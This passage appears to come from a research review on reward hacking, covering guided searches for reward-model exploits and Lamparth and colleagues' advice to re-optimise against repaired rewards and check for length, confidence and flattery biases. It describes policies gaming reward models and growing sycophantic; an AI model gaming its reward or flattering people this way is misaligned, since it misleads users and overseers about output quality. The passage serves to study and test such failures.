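Guided search partly answers the objection because it looks beyond a fixed set of responses, and a tester can repeat it after every repair. Bukharin and colleagues did this, and their search used about as much computation as training a policy. But when the attack stopped working, this showed only that one kind of search, starting from one language model, could no longer find exploits. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might still find some.

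Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the repaired reward before relying on it, using best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two different reference policies. The tester should then measure the true quality of the results and check for changes in length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published repair methods they surveyed had enough evidence of this kind to confirm that it worked. For twelve of the methods, researchers reported better results after optimisation but did not check whether other biases had grown. Even the recommended check can detect a new bias only in the features that the tester measures.
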